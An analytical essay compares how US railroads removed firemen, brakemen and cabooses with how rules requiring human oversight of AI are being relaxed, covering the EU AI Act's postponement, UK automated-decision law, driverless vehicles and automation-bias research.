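The same court showed the limits of deference that month in an airline case, in an opinion by Branch. The Department of Transportation, the FRA's parent department, had ended its approval of a joint venture between Delta and Aerovias de Mexico. According to Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed*, the court threw out that order partly because the department had focused on a single airport, when in earlier cases it had looked at competition across whole networks. A future FRA that repealed the crew rule without explaining its change of approach could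 lose in the same way.

Any further appeal against the crew rule would probably focus on whether an agency must explain why it departed from an order that a court has cancelled. Branch noted that the majority had cited no appeals court decision that settled the question. Even if the railroads won on that question, the FRA could adopt the rule again with a fuller explanation.

Repeal could also hurt the railroads that asked for it. If the federal rule does displace state crew laws, as the FRA expects, removing it could bring those laws back into force. The agency could try to block them again, this time with proper notice, but it would need a better reason than missing data, perhaps something closer to its finding that strobe lights didn't work. Without such a reason, a railroad might be subject to a state law that requires two-person crews and has no procedure for approving a one-person crew.

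## How earlier crew requirements ended: firemen, brakemen and cabooses

American railroads have already removed firemen, brakemen and cabooses from ordinary freight trains, although unions argued that each was necessary for safety. If evidence settled those disputes, better data might also settle the one over the conductor, but it may not help much if bargaining settled them.

### The full-crew laws

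Early in the twentieth century, many states passed "full-crew" laws that set a minimum crew for each train. Arkansas's law of 1907 required six people on freight trains of more than 25 cars: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. In 1913 the state also required six-person crews for switching cars in certain cities.

Opponents of train-crew laws responded with accident figures. *The Arguments For and Against Train-Crew Legislation* (1913), a pamphlet critical of the laws, covered twelve years of accidents to trainmen, as well as the air brakes and automatic couplers that had changed their work. The argument that better equipment makes part of the crew unnecessary therefore predates the diesel locomotive.

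In *Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railway Company v. Arkansas* (1911), the Supreme Court upheld the 1907 law as a safety measure, and it rejected two more challenges by 1931. The railroads tried again in the 1960s, arguing that diesel engines and other improvements had changed the facts. A federal trial court agreed in 1967, finding that full crews had "no substantial effect on safety of operations," and struck both laws down.

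The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1968. Railway employees had described accidents that a fireman's lookout helped to prevent, while the trial court had called the statistics "not entirely satisfactory either way". The justices held that when the evidence conflicts, a judge can't overrule the legislature's view of safety or demand convincing statistics for it. They said elected representatives should decide how much to pay for extra safety.

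The railroads also overstated what the requirement cost them. Their figure of $7.6 million a year was the total wages of the employees they wanted to remove. They admitted that the net cost was lower, partly because an engineer working without a fireman got extra pay.

The laws already exempted railroads with short lines. This freed all 17 railroads that ran only within Arkansas, while the 1907 law covered 10 of the 11 interstate railroads. The Court accepted the exemption partly because trains were slower on at least one short line, with a top speed of 35 miles per hour compared with 65 or 75 on the longer lines. The FRA gives small railroads easier terms today for similar reasons.

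The 1968 decision left open whether a freight train needed six people and returned the question to state politics and collective bargaining, where the railroads had already been fighting over firemen for 30 years.

### A fireman with no fire

When diesel passenger trains appeared in the mid-1930s, some railroads ran them with an engineer in the cab, a maintenance worker in the engine room and no fireman. Emergency Board No. 70, which looked back at this period in 1949, found that these trains had covered considerable distances safely and on time. (An emergency board is a panel that the president appoints to investigate a railway labour dispute and recommend terms, which neither side has to accept.)

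The firemen's union secured the National Diesel Agreement in 1937, before diesels became common. It required a fireman on every diesel with more than 90,000 pounds on its driving wheels, and on streamlined and main-line passenger trains regardless of the locomotive's weight. The agreement immediately created only about 230 jobs, but the union official who reported it to local leaders thought the jobs on future locomotives mattered more. By 1963, diesels were hauling 97 percent of freight tonnage.

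Safety evidence can't explain this agreement, because the railroads conceded even though the early trains without firemen had a good safety record. Feinsinger, Kerr and Rosenman (1963) wrote in *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 154* that they did not know what, if anything, the railroads had received in return.

The fireman's job then changed to fit the agreement. On a diesel, he kept a lookout on the left side, called signals to the engineer and patrolled the engine room. Union witnesses told Emergency Board No. 70 that engine-room work took about 30 percent of the running time, while railroad witnesses gave a much lower figure. The union argued that a diesel needed two firemen because one person couldn't be in the cab and the engine room at once. The railroads estimated that a second fireman would cost more than $40 million a year.

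In 1943, an emergency board recommended against a general requirement for a second fireman. By 1949, there was more evidence for its view. Diesels had lower accident rates than steam locomotives and a much better view from the cab, and automatic controls were reducing the work in the engine room. The union had identified real tasks for the fireman, but these continued to be automated.

The weight limit gave railroads an incentive to buy small locomotives. General Electric's popular 44-ton model weighed 88,000 pounds, light enough to work in a yard without a fireman.

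### The commission and the near-strike of 1963

In 1959 the major railroads told the unions that they would decide for themselves how many people to put on a train. Both sides asked for a presidential commission, and President Eisenhower created one in 1960. When President Kennedy received its report, he recalled that both sides had agreed to let the commission study the dispute and recommend a settlement (Kennedy, 1962).

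The commission had five members each from the unions, the railroads and the public. It held 96 days of hearings, which produced 15,306 pages of testimony and 20,319 pages of exhibits, and its public members also rode on trains. It recommended eliminating firemen on freight and yard diesels, reducing the number of brakemen and compensating those who lost their jobs. The report was not binding, and although the railroads reluctantly accepted it, the unions did not.

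In a similar Canadian dispute, a brief strike at Canadian Pacific ended in January 1957 when the two sides agreed to a royal commission and to renegotiate afterwards, according to okthepk.ca's *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*. This gave the inquiry a definite place in the bargaining, which the American one lacked.

By May 1963 the American railroads and unions were closer than their slogans suggested. Feinsinger and colleagues reported that the railroads thought other employees could do most of the fireman's work, and did not call it useless. The unions implied that some jobs in daylight yard work and on branch lines could be eliminated.

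The board proposed letting a railroad leave a fireman's job empty when it fell vacant. The union would have five days to object and would then have to show that the change unduly endangered safety or overburdened the rest of the crew. The job would stay empty in the meantime. Under the 2024 crew rule, a large railroad must instead show that running without a second crew member is safe, and must keep the job filled until the change is approved.

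This proposal failed too. With a national strike approaching, Congress passed Public Law 88-108 on 28 August 1963. According to the National Mediation Board's *1964 Annual Report* (1964), the law sent two questions to binding arbitration: whether freight and yard diesels needed firemen, and how many other crew members trains needed. It limited any award to two years. Congress had never before ordered compulsory arbitration to prevent a national rail strike.

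### Arbitration Award 282

The arbitration board had two members from the unions, two from the railroads and three neutrals. It heard more than 40 witnesses over 29 days and issued its award on 26 November 1963, with both union members dissenting. Justice William Douglas set out the award's terms in his dissent in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railroad Co* (1966).

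Railroads could eliminate 90 percent of the firemen's jobs in each local seniority district. The union could choose which 10 percent to keep, on grounds of safety or workload. Every yard locomotive without a dead-man control, which stops the engine if the engineer lets go, also had to keep its fireman.

The award protected the firemen already employed more than the job itself. A fireman with ten years' seniority could stay on as a fireman or an engineer. Railroads had to keep those with two to ten years in engine service or offer them a comparable position. The Harvard Crimson (1963) reported that only about 3,500 of 40,000 firemen would lose their jobs, with partial benefits while they looked for work. The rest could stay until they died, retired, quit or got another suitable offer.

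The neutral members rejected the charge, "frequently and irresponsibly made", that firemen did nothing useful, but concluded that others could do most of their work. If an engineer collapsed on a freight train, for example, the head brakeman was usually in the cab and could take over.

In that finding, the arbitrators relied on another person, the head brakeman, as well as on better machines, to replace the fireman. The railroads likewise accepted firemen on passenger diesels, where the cab held only two people, but argued that on freight trains two people could do the work of three. They cannot use that argument to cut a crew from two to one. They now have to show that alerters, PTC and staff on the ground can do what the head brakeman was there to do in 1963.

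### What happened to safety

Railroads removed firemen quickly. Hours worked by firemen fell 20 percent in the first year, and by 1967 they were less than half the 1963 level. Accidents rose by 50 percent over the same period. Fisher and Kraft (1971), in *The Effect of the Removal of the Firemen on Railroad Accidents, 1962-1967*, tested whether the two changes were statistically related.

If half the trains lost their firemen and traffic stayed the same, the accident rate on those trains would have had to double for their absence alone to raise total accidents by 50 percent. That is possible, but it is a large effect to attribute to the loss of one lookout when a brakeman was usually still in the cab. The trial court in the Arkansas case also pointed out that accidents had been increasing before the award, so there was probably another cause as well.

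The award made it harder to compare trains with and without firemen. Because the union chose which jobs to keep, the trains that still had firemen were likely to be the more dangerous ones, which could make firemen look useless or even harmful. State crew laws offered a fairer comparison, because they kept firemen on ordinary trains in some states while neighbouring states allowed railways to remove them. Researchers would still have had to allow for differences in track and traffic.

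The safety question came up again in 1970, when the union sought to restore many of the lost jobs. The union gave Emergency Board No. 177 (1970) econometric charts and expert testimony linking the accidents to the absence of firemen, and medical evidence on the stress of driving without a fireman. The railroads replied that the accident figures had little or nothing to do with firemen.

The board did not find the union's evidence compelling and thought most of it repeated what earlier boards had heard. The board also heard that railroads had eliminated about 18,000 jobs under the award and saved more than $1 billion in six years. Restoring those jobs would have raised the annual cost of firemen from $179 million to $412 million, about two-thirds of the industry's net operating income in 1969.

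The union had to prove that the change was harmful and couldn't, so the jobs stayed gone.

### Asking the voters

Award 282 did not override state laws. A spokesman for three railroads had told Congress that full-crew laws in 13 states protected 25.9 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. The railroads could challenge those laws in court, as they did in Arkansas, or try to have them repealed.

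In November 1964, California voters approved a measure that, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 17, Railroad Labor Initiative (1964)*, repealed several crew laws, ended the state regulator's power to set the number of brakemen and made Award 282 effective in the state. It also provided that no state law could prevent a railroad from staffing its trains under a federal award or a labour agreement. Congress had limited the award to two years, but the California law had no such limit.

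Voters approved the measure, which became the "Railroad Anti-Featherbedding Law". Featherbedding means making an employer pay for workers it doesn't need. The law's text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 6900.5*, stresses that the award grew out of a commission both sides had requested. Two state senators and a women's club leader signed the official argument in favour, according to *Railroad Train Crews* (1964). Officials of the firemen's and trainmen's unions signed the argument against.

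Washington followed in 1966, repealing a law that required six people on freight trains of 25 or more cars. In *Initiative Measure 233* (1966), supporters of repeal called the law obsolete and said it cost more than $4 million a year. They also said that boards under two presidents had found firemen unnecessary, and that fewer brakemen "will not impair safety or efficiency".

The paragraph voters got in place of the commission's 35,000 pages was a selective summary. Kennedy's emergency board had wanted unions to be able to contest individual jobs, and the arbitrators had let them keep one fireman's job in ten and refused to set a national number of brakemen.

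The unions gave their clearest answer in the Arkansas case, which they were fighting in the same years. They argued that firemen and extra brakemen kept watch, relieved the engineer in emergencies and made repairs while the train was moving. Trains had become longer and faster, and more cars were using road crossings, so they argued that new dangers had offset the improvements in equipment.

Washington's voters repealed the law by 591,051 to 339,978, or 63 percent to 37, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington 1966 ballot measures*. Arizona passed a similar measure in 1964 with 52.76 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 200, Railroad Anti-Featherbedding Initiative (1964)*. But Arkansas's voters had decisively refused to repeal their crew laws in 1958, and New York's legislature repealed two of its three laws in 1966 but kept the one that required a fireman.

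These votes are weak evidence of whether the crews were needed, since people in Arkansas and Washington reached opposite conclusions about very similar laws. Repeal was not final either, since California and Washington both have crew laws again.

### How the fireman's job finally ended

Emergency Board No. 177 thought only a freely negotiated settlement would last, because imposed ones had produced years of lawsuits. It based its recommendations on terms the two sides had tentatively accepted in mediation. Under these terms, railroads would combine the fireman's and brakeman's jobs. They would hire no new firemen, and the existing ones would keep their protection until they left. The union would stop opposing the repeal of state full-crew laws.

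A union merger had made this deal possible. Until 1969, firemen and brakemen belonged to different unions, so combining the jobs meant that one union would lose members to the other. That year, the two unions and two smaller ones merged into the United Transportation Union. The mediation then broke down over portable radios, which the railroads wanted to include and the union wanted to discuss separately.

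As late as June 1985, the railroads and the union addressed the question of firemen in a national agreement, according to Emergency Board No. 208. Later that year, a presidential panel found firemen unnecessary on diesels and recommended eliminating about 5,000 remaining jobs by attrition (not replacing people who leave), according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen’s Jobs Are a Thing of the*.

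The main official finding about safety changed very little between 1962 and 1985. Most of those 23 years were spent deciding what to do about the people who held the job. The evidence helped the railroads because it gave Congress, arbitrators and voters a respectable reason to act, but it did not persuade the union.

### The brakemen

There was no inquiry into brakemen comparable to the major one into firemen. Under Award 282, the arbitrators left the number of brakemen to local boards because they considered a national crew size "wholly unrealistic". In Arkansas, the local awards called for two brakemen on main lines and one on branch lines, while state law still required three.

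From the late 1970s, railroads negotiated away most of the remaining brakeman jobs, one company at a time. They typically guaranteed the jobs of existing employees, paid the smaller crews extra and offered severance to employees who agreed to leave early. In 1991 Congress ended a national strike by imposing an emergency board's recommendations, which sent unresolved crew-size disputes to local talks, with arbitration if those failed.

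The buyouts gave brakemen a share of the savings, and no regulator had to find that the smaller crew was as safe. A union may accept a generous offer for a change it still considers risky, so the deals are weak evidence that the smaller crew was safe.

### The caboose and its replacement

According to *Trains*, the caboose crew at the back of the train watched the cars for defects, did the paperwork, threw switches, monitored the air brakes, checked whether the rear of the train was moving, and applied the brakes in an emergency.

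By the 1980s, machines did much of the caboose crew's work better. According to Union Pacific's history of the caboose, trackside detectors found overheated bearings and dragging equipment more reliably than people could. Freight cars had become too tall to see over, and computers had replaced the paperwork. Cabooses also cost about $80,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An End Ride Into History*.

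In a 1985 recommendation, the National Transportation Safety Board added a safety reason for moving the conductor to the front of the train. It reviewed accidents in which engineers had broken rules, and in most of them the conductor was in the caboose, too far away to supervise the engineer properly. The unions can now use the same finding to defend the conductor's place in the cab.

The union had bargained over cabooses but failed to save them. Emergency Board No. 195 describes months of failed negotiations, then mediation until the end of May 1982. A national agreement that year let railroads start running trains without cabooses, and another in 1985 extended the change.

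The union also sought state laws requiring cabooses. Montana passed one in 1983, after a hearing at which a railroad lobbyist gave legislators the agreement the union had signed, as the Montana Legislature recorded. In 1985 the union tried to get caboose laws in 25 states and failed in all of them. In 1987 the railroads asked Montana to let them carry out the national agreements, pointing out that other contracts set the number of people on a train, with or without a caboose (Montana Legislature (1987)). That was true, but the union correctly expected further crew cuts to follow.

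The end-of-train device took over most of the caboose crew's work with the brakes, but the early, one-way version could only report the air pressure at the rear. This was a serious gap because an engineer applies a train's brakes by letting air out of a pipe that runs along all the cars. If something blocks the pipe near the front, the brakes behind the blockage may not respond. Someone in a caboose could open a valve and stop the train from the rear. A two-way device also lets the engineer open a valve at the rear by radio.

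Canada dealt with this gap in advance by making two-way devices a condition of removing cabooses in 1987, while American railroads could remove cabooses without them. The Federal Railroad Administration (1997) says it promised in 1986 to keep watching the technology. Two unions, three state regulators and the National Transportation Safety Board then pressed it to require two-way devices on trains in certain territories. Congress intervened in 1992, and the FRA adopted its requirement in 1997.

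By then the FRA had identified eleven accidents that two-way devices might have prevented. McCord, an FRA official with almost 30 years' experience, wrote in *FRA Certification Helpline* that the device could have prevented two accidents at Cajon, California, in 1994 and 1996, or made them less severe. Railroads should have matched the caboose's emergency brake before they gave up cabooses, though the delay did not mean that they should have kept cabooses.

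Smaller duties got lost as well. In 1987 the National Transportation Safety Board found that the rules on where to put hazardous cars in a train still referred to an "occupied caboose". It recommended changing the wording and attaching a weatherproof container to the rear of the train to hold a list of the cars for emergency crews, and suggested a large yellow plastic envelope would do. A regulator could have found these gaps beforehand by listing the caboose crew's tasks, as the FRA now asks railroads to do for the conductor.

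### Six ways to relax a requirement

The railroads and their allies used six methods in these disputes, often several at once. The table gives an example of each and indicates whether anyone had to show that safety would not get worse.

| Method | Example | Who decided | Was equal safety a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Crew laws in California (1964) and Washington (1966) | Voters | No |
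| Arbitration | Award 282 on firemen (1963) | A seven-member board | No, though the board had to consider safety |
| Attrition | The last firemen, from 1985 | A presidential panel recommended it | No |
| Exemption | Light diesels under the 1937 agreement, and short lines in Arkansas | Railroads and the union, and the legislature | No |
| Redefined duties | The combined fireman and brakeman (1970) | An emergency board proposed it, using terms from mediation | No |
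| A substitute device | The end-of-train device, in the 1980s | Railroads and the union, and later the FRA | No, though Canada required a two-way device |

None of these methods required the "as safe or safer" comparison that the FRA adopted in 2024, so railroads now face a stricter test than they did when they removed the fireman, the brakeman or the caboose. The stricter test is defensible, although railroads could call it unfair, because the earlier changes left at least two people on the train and the FRA spent a decade closing the safety gap left by removing the caboose.

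Attrition is the easiest method to miss, because it needs no vote and nobody loses a job. As the protected workers retire, fewer people have a personal reason to defend the requirement, and eventually there may be nobody left who can explain what the job was for. The guarantees that keep a conductor on each Class I train are also ending through attrition.

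## How rules requiring a human in AI systems are being relaxed

American railroads took decades to remove the fireman, the brakeman and the caboose. Rules that require a human in AI systems are much younger, and legislators have already started to loosen them. In Europe, a postponement took effect six days before the postponed duties were due to start. Most of the methods are ones the railroads used, such as exemptions, new definitions and substitute devices.

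### The AI Act's overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies many of its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification (recognising people from a distance, usually by their faces), and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products.

The act's current rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the company that makes a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. The company must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

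Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally doesn't set how many people must be present, as the American crew rule does, or require anyone to review each decision. Oversight only has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. This requires more than having someone present, but compliance is harder to check, and a company could halve its team of overseers without clearly breaking the rule.

Remote biometric identification is the exception, because users may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is probably the closest thing in AI law to a two-person crew. A passage in the act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets the person operating the system be one of the two and suggests that an automatic log of their checks could be enough. Such a log would show that two people responded, but not whether either of them looked carefully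 at the faces.

The two-person requirement also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border guards are among the most likely users of this technology, and a false match can lead to an arrest, so the exemption covers many of the cases where a second check matters most. Legislators who use the exemption don't have to show that one verifier is as accurate as two.

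Some exemption is reasonable, since an officer looking for a kidnapped child may not have time to find a second verifier. But that would justify exempting emergencies, not whole branches of government. One person is still required, because other parts of the act bar the police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

### Postponing the duties

None of these oversight duties applied in early December 2026. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The regulation also makes several other changes that affect human oversight.

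| Change | Effect on human oversight | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Later start dates | No duty until December 2027 or August 2028 | Standards and national authorities were late |
| Existing models | Companies can keep selling them without meeting the duty while the design stays the same | Makers needed more time and clearer rules |
| Narrower meaning of "safety component" | Fewer products count as high-risk | The old definition risked covering too much |
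| Overlapping product law | The Commission can limit Article 14 for some products | Other law must protect people at least as well |
| Machinery | Article 14 will not apply directly | The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law |
| Staff training | Companies must support their staff's knowledge of AI, where they once had to ensure it | The old duty burdened smaller firms |

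The reasons for the delay are administrative and fair, since a company can't easily comply with a duty before anyone has published the standards for it. But they are unrelated to whether people need less protection in the meantime.

The exemption for existing models will outlast the delay. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. (The 2024 act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.) The FRA attached reporting and safety conditions when it let small railroads keep their established one-person trains, but the European exemption has no such conditions. It gives companies a reason to rush products to market before December 2027 and then avoid improving them, much as the 1937 weight limit encouraged railroads to buy small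 diesels.

Only the provision on overlapping product law contains a test of equal protection. The Commission may limit Article 14 for certain products if other EU law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, and if the overall level of protection does not fall. This resembles the American "as safe or safer" test, but the Commission would compare legal requirements, while the FRA compares two ways of running a particular train. The Commission could therefore find two laws equivalent even if they work very differently in a factory.

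Moving machinery into a separate law also risks omitting requirements, because someone has to transfer every relevant one. American regulators faced a similar task when cabooses disappeared, and they left in place a rule that still referred to an "occupied caboose".

### Automated decisions about people

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company or public body normally can't make a decision without human involvement if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing them a loan. It can do so only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes the automated decision necessary, or a law allows it.

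The Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have resisted the change, as a draft compromise in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with new rules that took full effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make most of the decisions that Article 22 covered without a human. The old conditions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. When no human is involved, an organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide a human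 to intervene if they ask.

The British arrangement has therefore moved the human from before the decision to after it. Railroads that want to move the conductor from the train to a truck are proposing a similar change. But while a lone engineer knows when to call for help, a rejected job applicant may not know that a machine made the decision or that it made a mistake, so the British arrangement depends heavily on organisations telling people clearly what happened.

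Whether the safeguards apply also depends on what counts as "meaningful human involvement". They apply to decisions without it, which count as solely automated. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that certain cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement. They could tighten the rules this way, but they could also declare that a brief look at a score is enough, which would take many decisions outside the safeguards without changing the act. The FRA made a comparable choice when it decided not to count conductors in trucks as part of the crew on the train.

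The intelligence services already have a looser definition, which exempts their decisions from the restriction if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result, even if no one uses that opportunity. The police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

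The government's evidence for the change was mostly about costs and public opinion. *Data Use and Access Bill* (2024), by the RPC, the committee that checks the government's impact assessments, confirmed an estimated net saving to business of £208.5 million a year, but that figure covers the whole bill. The UK government's *Data Use and Access Act enactment impact assessment* cites a 2021 survey in which only 8 percent of people chose the right not to be subject to automated decisions as their most important data right. However, 37 percent said they knew nothing about that right, so the survey is weak evidence that people don't need it. The assessment also cites another survey, in which 64 percent worried that professionals assessing job applicants would rely too heavily on technology.

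The government wrote that it did not expect worse outcomes for individuals, because the proposals were designed to keep key safeguards. This is a prediction rather than a comparison of decisions made with and without a human. Such a comparison would have been much easier than one between train crews of different sizes, because lenders and employers make these decisions in huge numbers.

### Taking the safety driver out

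A safety driver sits in an automated car or truck, ready to take over if the system fails. California created three permits for removing this person in stages. The first lets a company test with a safety driver, the second without one, and the third lets it offer the vehicles to the public. For the second permit, a company needs a communication link to a remote operator and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters. This resembles the FRA's special approval, with someone in a control centre replacing the person on board. But California's original rules relied largely on the company's own certification that its vehicles were safe, and did not require it to compare the driverless vehicle with the same vehicle carrying a safety driver.

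The closest parallel to a train crew is the team in Uber's automated test cars in Arizona. Each car carried two employees until late 2017, when Uber cut the team to one, which did not require a regulator's approval. On 18 March 2018, a car with a lone safety driver struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to predict her path, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

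The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that removing the second employee had increased the demands on the first and taken away a safeguard against complacency. Unions make nearly the same argument about train crews. However, a single crash can't show how much a second person helps, and the second employee used to spend part of the time recording data.

The published crash comparisons nonetheless favour at least one company's driverless cars. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo, compares crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

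| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92 percent lower |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82 percent lower |
| Suspected serious injury or death | 85 percent lower |

Waymo has an interest in the result, but this is far better evidence than anyone has for one-person trains, because it includes both crashes and miles driven. It compares a driverless car with an ordinary human driver, which is a sensible baseline for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, since the alternative is a taxi with a driver. It doesn't measure the effect of putting a safety driver in the same car.

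The study also covers too few miles to support strong conclusions about deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that an automated fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers. They used the same method that produces the figure of 2.2 million accident-free miles for one-person trains, applied to a rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles.

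A favourable crash rate also does not measure how a vehicle behaves after a collision. In April 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, reported 54 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. That October, one of its cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. A person inside would probably have realised that someone was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The second person on a train is also hardest to replace after a collision.

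The process has been less formal in trucking. Aurora, an automated trucking company, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Texas law didn't require a person on board, so the company relied mainly on its own safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Within weeks, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though it maintained that the truck didn't need one.

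### Two people on the train, none in the truck

The American transport bill that would require two people on large railroads' freight trains would also make it easier to run trucks with nobody on board. The Department of Transportation would set a national performance-based standard, and manufacturers would have to present a safety case, report to the department and meet existing trucking regulations (Hettinger, Peters and colleagues, 2026, *A Closer Look at the BUILD America 250 Act*).

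According to *ANS to H.R. 8870, BUILD America 250 Act*, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's summary of the bill, an advisory committee would recommend how existing trucking rules should apply to remote drivers, remote assistants and "driverless dispatch operators". The bill would also confirm that the department can override state laws on automated trucks. California's legislature has twice passed bills to require a human in heavy automated trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. If a later governor signed such a bill, the department might be able to block the resulting law.

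The bill's short clause on warning lights deals more directly with human presence. Federal rules now require the driver of a truck stopped on a highway to put out warning triangles or flares. Whoever wrote that rule assumed someone would be there to do it. The bill would allow flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead. Like the end-of-train device, the beacons would substitute for something a person did, and they may not do all of it. A triangle placed well behind the truck can warn drivers coming around a bend who can't yet see the cab.

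Under the bill, a large railroad would have to keep a second person even if it had good evidence that one was enough, while a truck manufacturer could remove the only person by making a satisfactory safety case. For other exemptions from federal trucking rules, the bill is closer to the FRA's test. They must not "degrade the level of safety", and companies that hold them must regularly report incidents. The committee's summary doesn't mention a similar safety baseline for driverless trucks, although the new standard could include one.

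The House committee approved the whole bill, including the rail measure, by 62 votes to 2.

### When the reviewer stops reviewing

A requirement can also weaken while its wording stays the same. *Recruitment rewired*, a study by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that some employers described their tools as "decision support" when the tools might have been making the decisions. Because these employers didn't think they were making automated decisions, they had not set up the safeguards the law requires for such decisions.

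One company in the study received around 10,000 applications for 100 places and asked everyone who met the basic requirements to complete a personality assessment. If a recruiter spent five minutes on each of the 10,000 applicants, the work would take about 833 hours, or 21 full-time weeks. At 30 seconds each, it would take two weeks, but 30 seconds is hardly enough time to form an independent view. The ICO found that efficiency and meaningful human involvement conflicted most visibly when employers rejected applicants.

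Companies' own reports are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey of organisations using AI in which 84 percent said they checked its output and 2 percent reported no oversight. It also reports that 1 percent of businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decisions in 2024, and suggests that the figure is low because many systems keep a human involved. The recruitment study points to another explanation, that some businesses don't recognise automated decisions when they make them.

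The ICO has asked businesses to review their automated hiring and is consulting on how to judge whether human involvement is meaningful. Its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), will feed into a statutory code of practice. Until that work is finished, employers have to make much of this judgment themselves.

### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Experiments suggest that reviewers often follow a machine's mistakes, even when reviewing is their whole job. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy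 fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) reports a similar effect in hiring. In the study, 528 participants chose candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI that preferred certain racial groups. They chose candidates from different groups at about equal rates without AI or with unbiased recommendations, but favoured the AI's preferred groups up to 90 percent of the time when the recommendations were biased. The participants were not hiring for real jobs, so professional recruiters might be more careful, though they would also have more applications to get through.

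Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the human was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Suppose a machine errs in a share *e* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors but wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct answers. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *e*), so the reviewer reduces errors only if *ce* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*).

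Suppose a reviewer catches half of a machine's errors and wrongly changes 2 percent of its correct answers (both figures are invented). If the machine has a 10 percent error rate, review cuts it to 6.8 percent. If the machine improves to a 1 percent error rate, the same reviewer raises it to about 2.5 percent. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Review may still be worth having if the machine's rare mistakes are disastrous and the reviewer's are harmless.

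The reviewer probably won't stay as good, either. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that accurate systems win people's trust, and that people who trust a system are less likely to notice when it fails. In the formula, *c* would fall along with *e*. The essay argues that Article 14 doesn't seriously address this problem. That is a little harsh, because the article requires makers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, though overseers who know about the bias can still be affected by it.

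### Does weak oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies can do harm. Green reviewed 41 of them and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. In Green's view, the policies legitimise flawed systems by leading officials and the public to believe that someone is catching the errors, and they let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the person nominally in charge. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit the plan to democratic review.

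The experiments show that reviewers miss many errors, but they don't show that officials would reject a flawed system if they could no longer promise human review. An agency that admits its reviewers catch almost no errors could scrap the system or dismiss the reviewers, and dismissing the reviewers is usually cheaper. Green's criticism could help those who want to remove the human and keep the algorithm, which is the opposite of what Green recommends.

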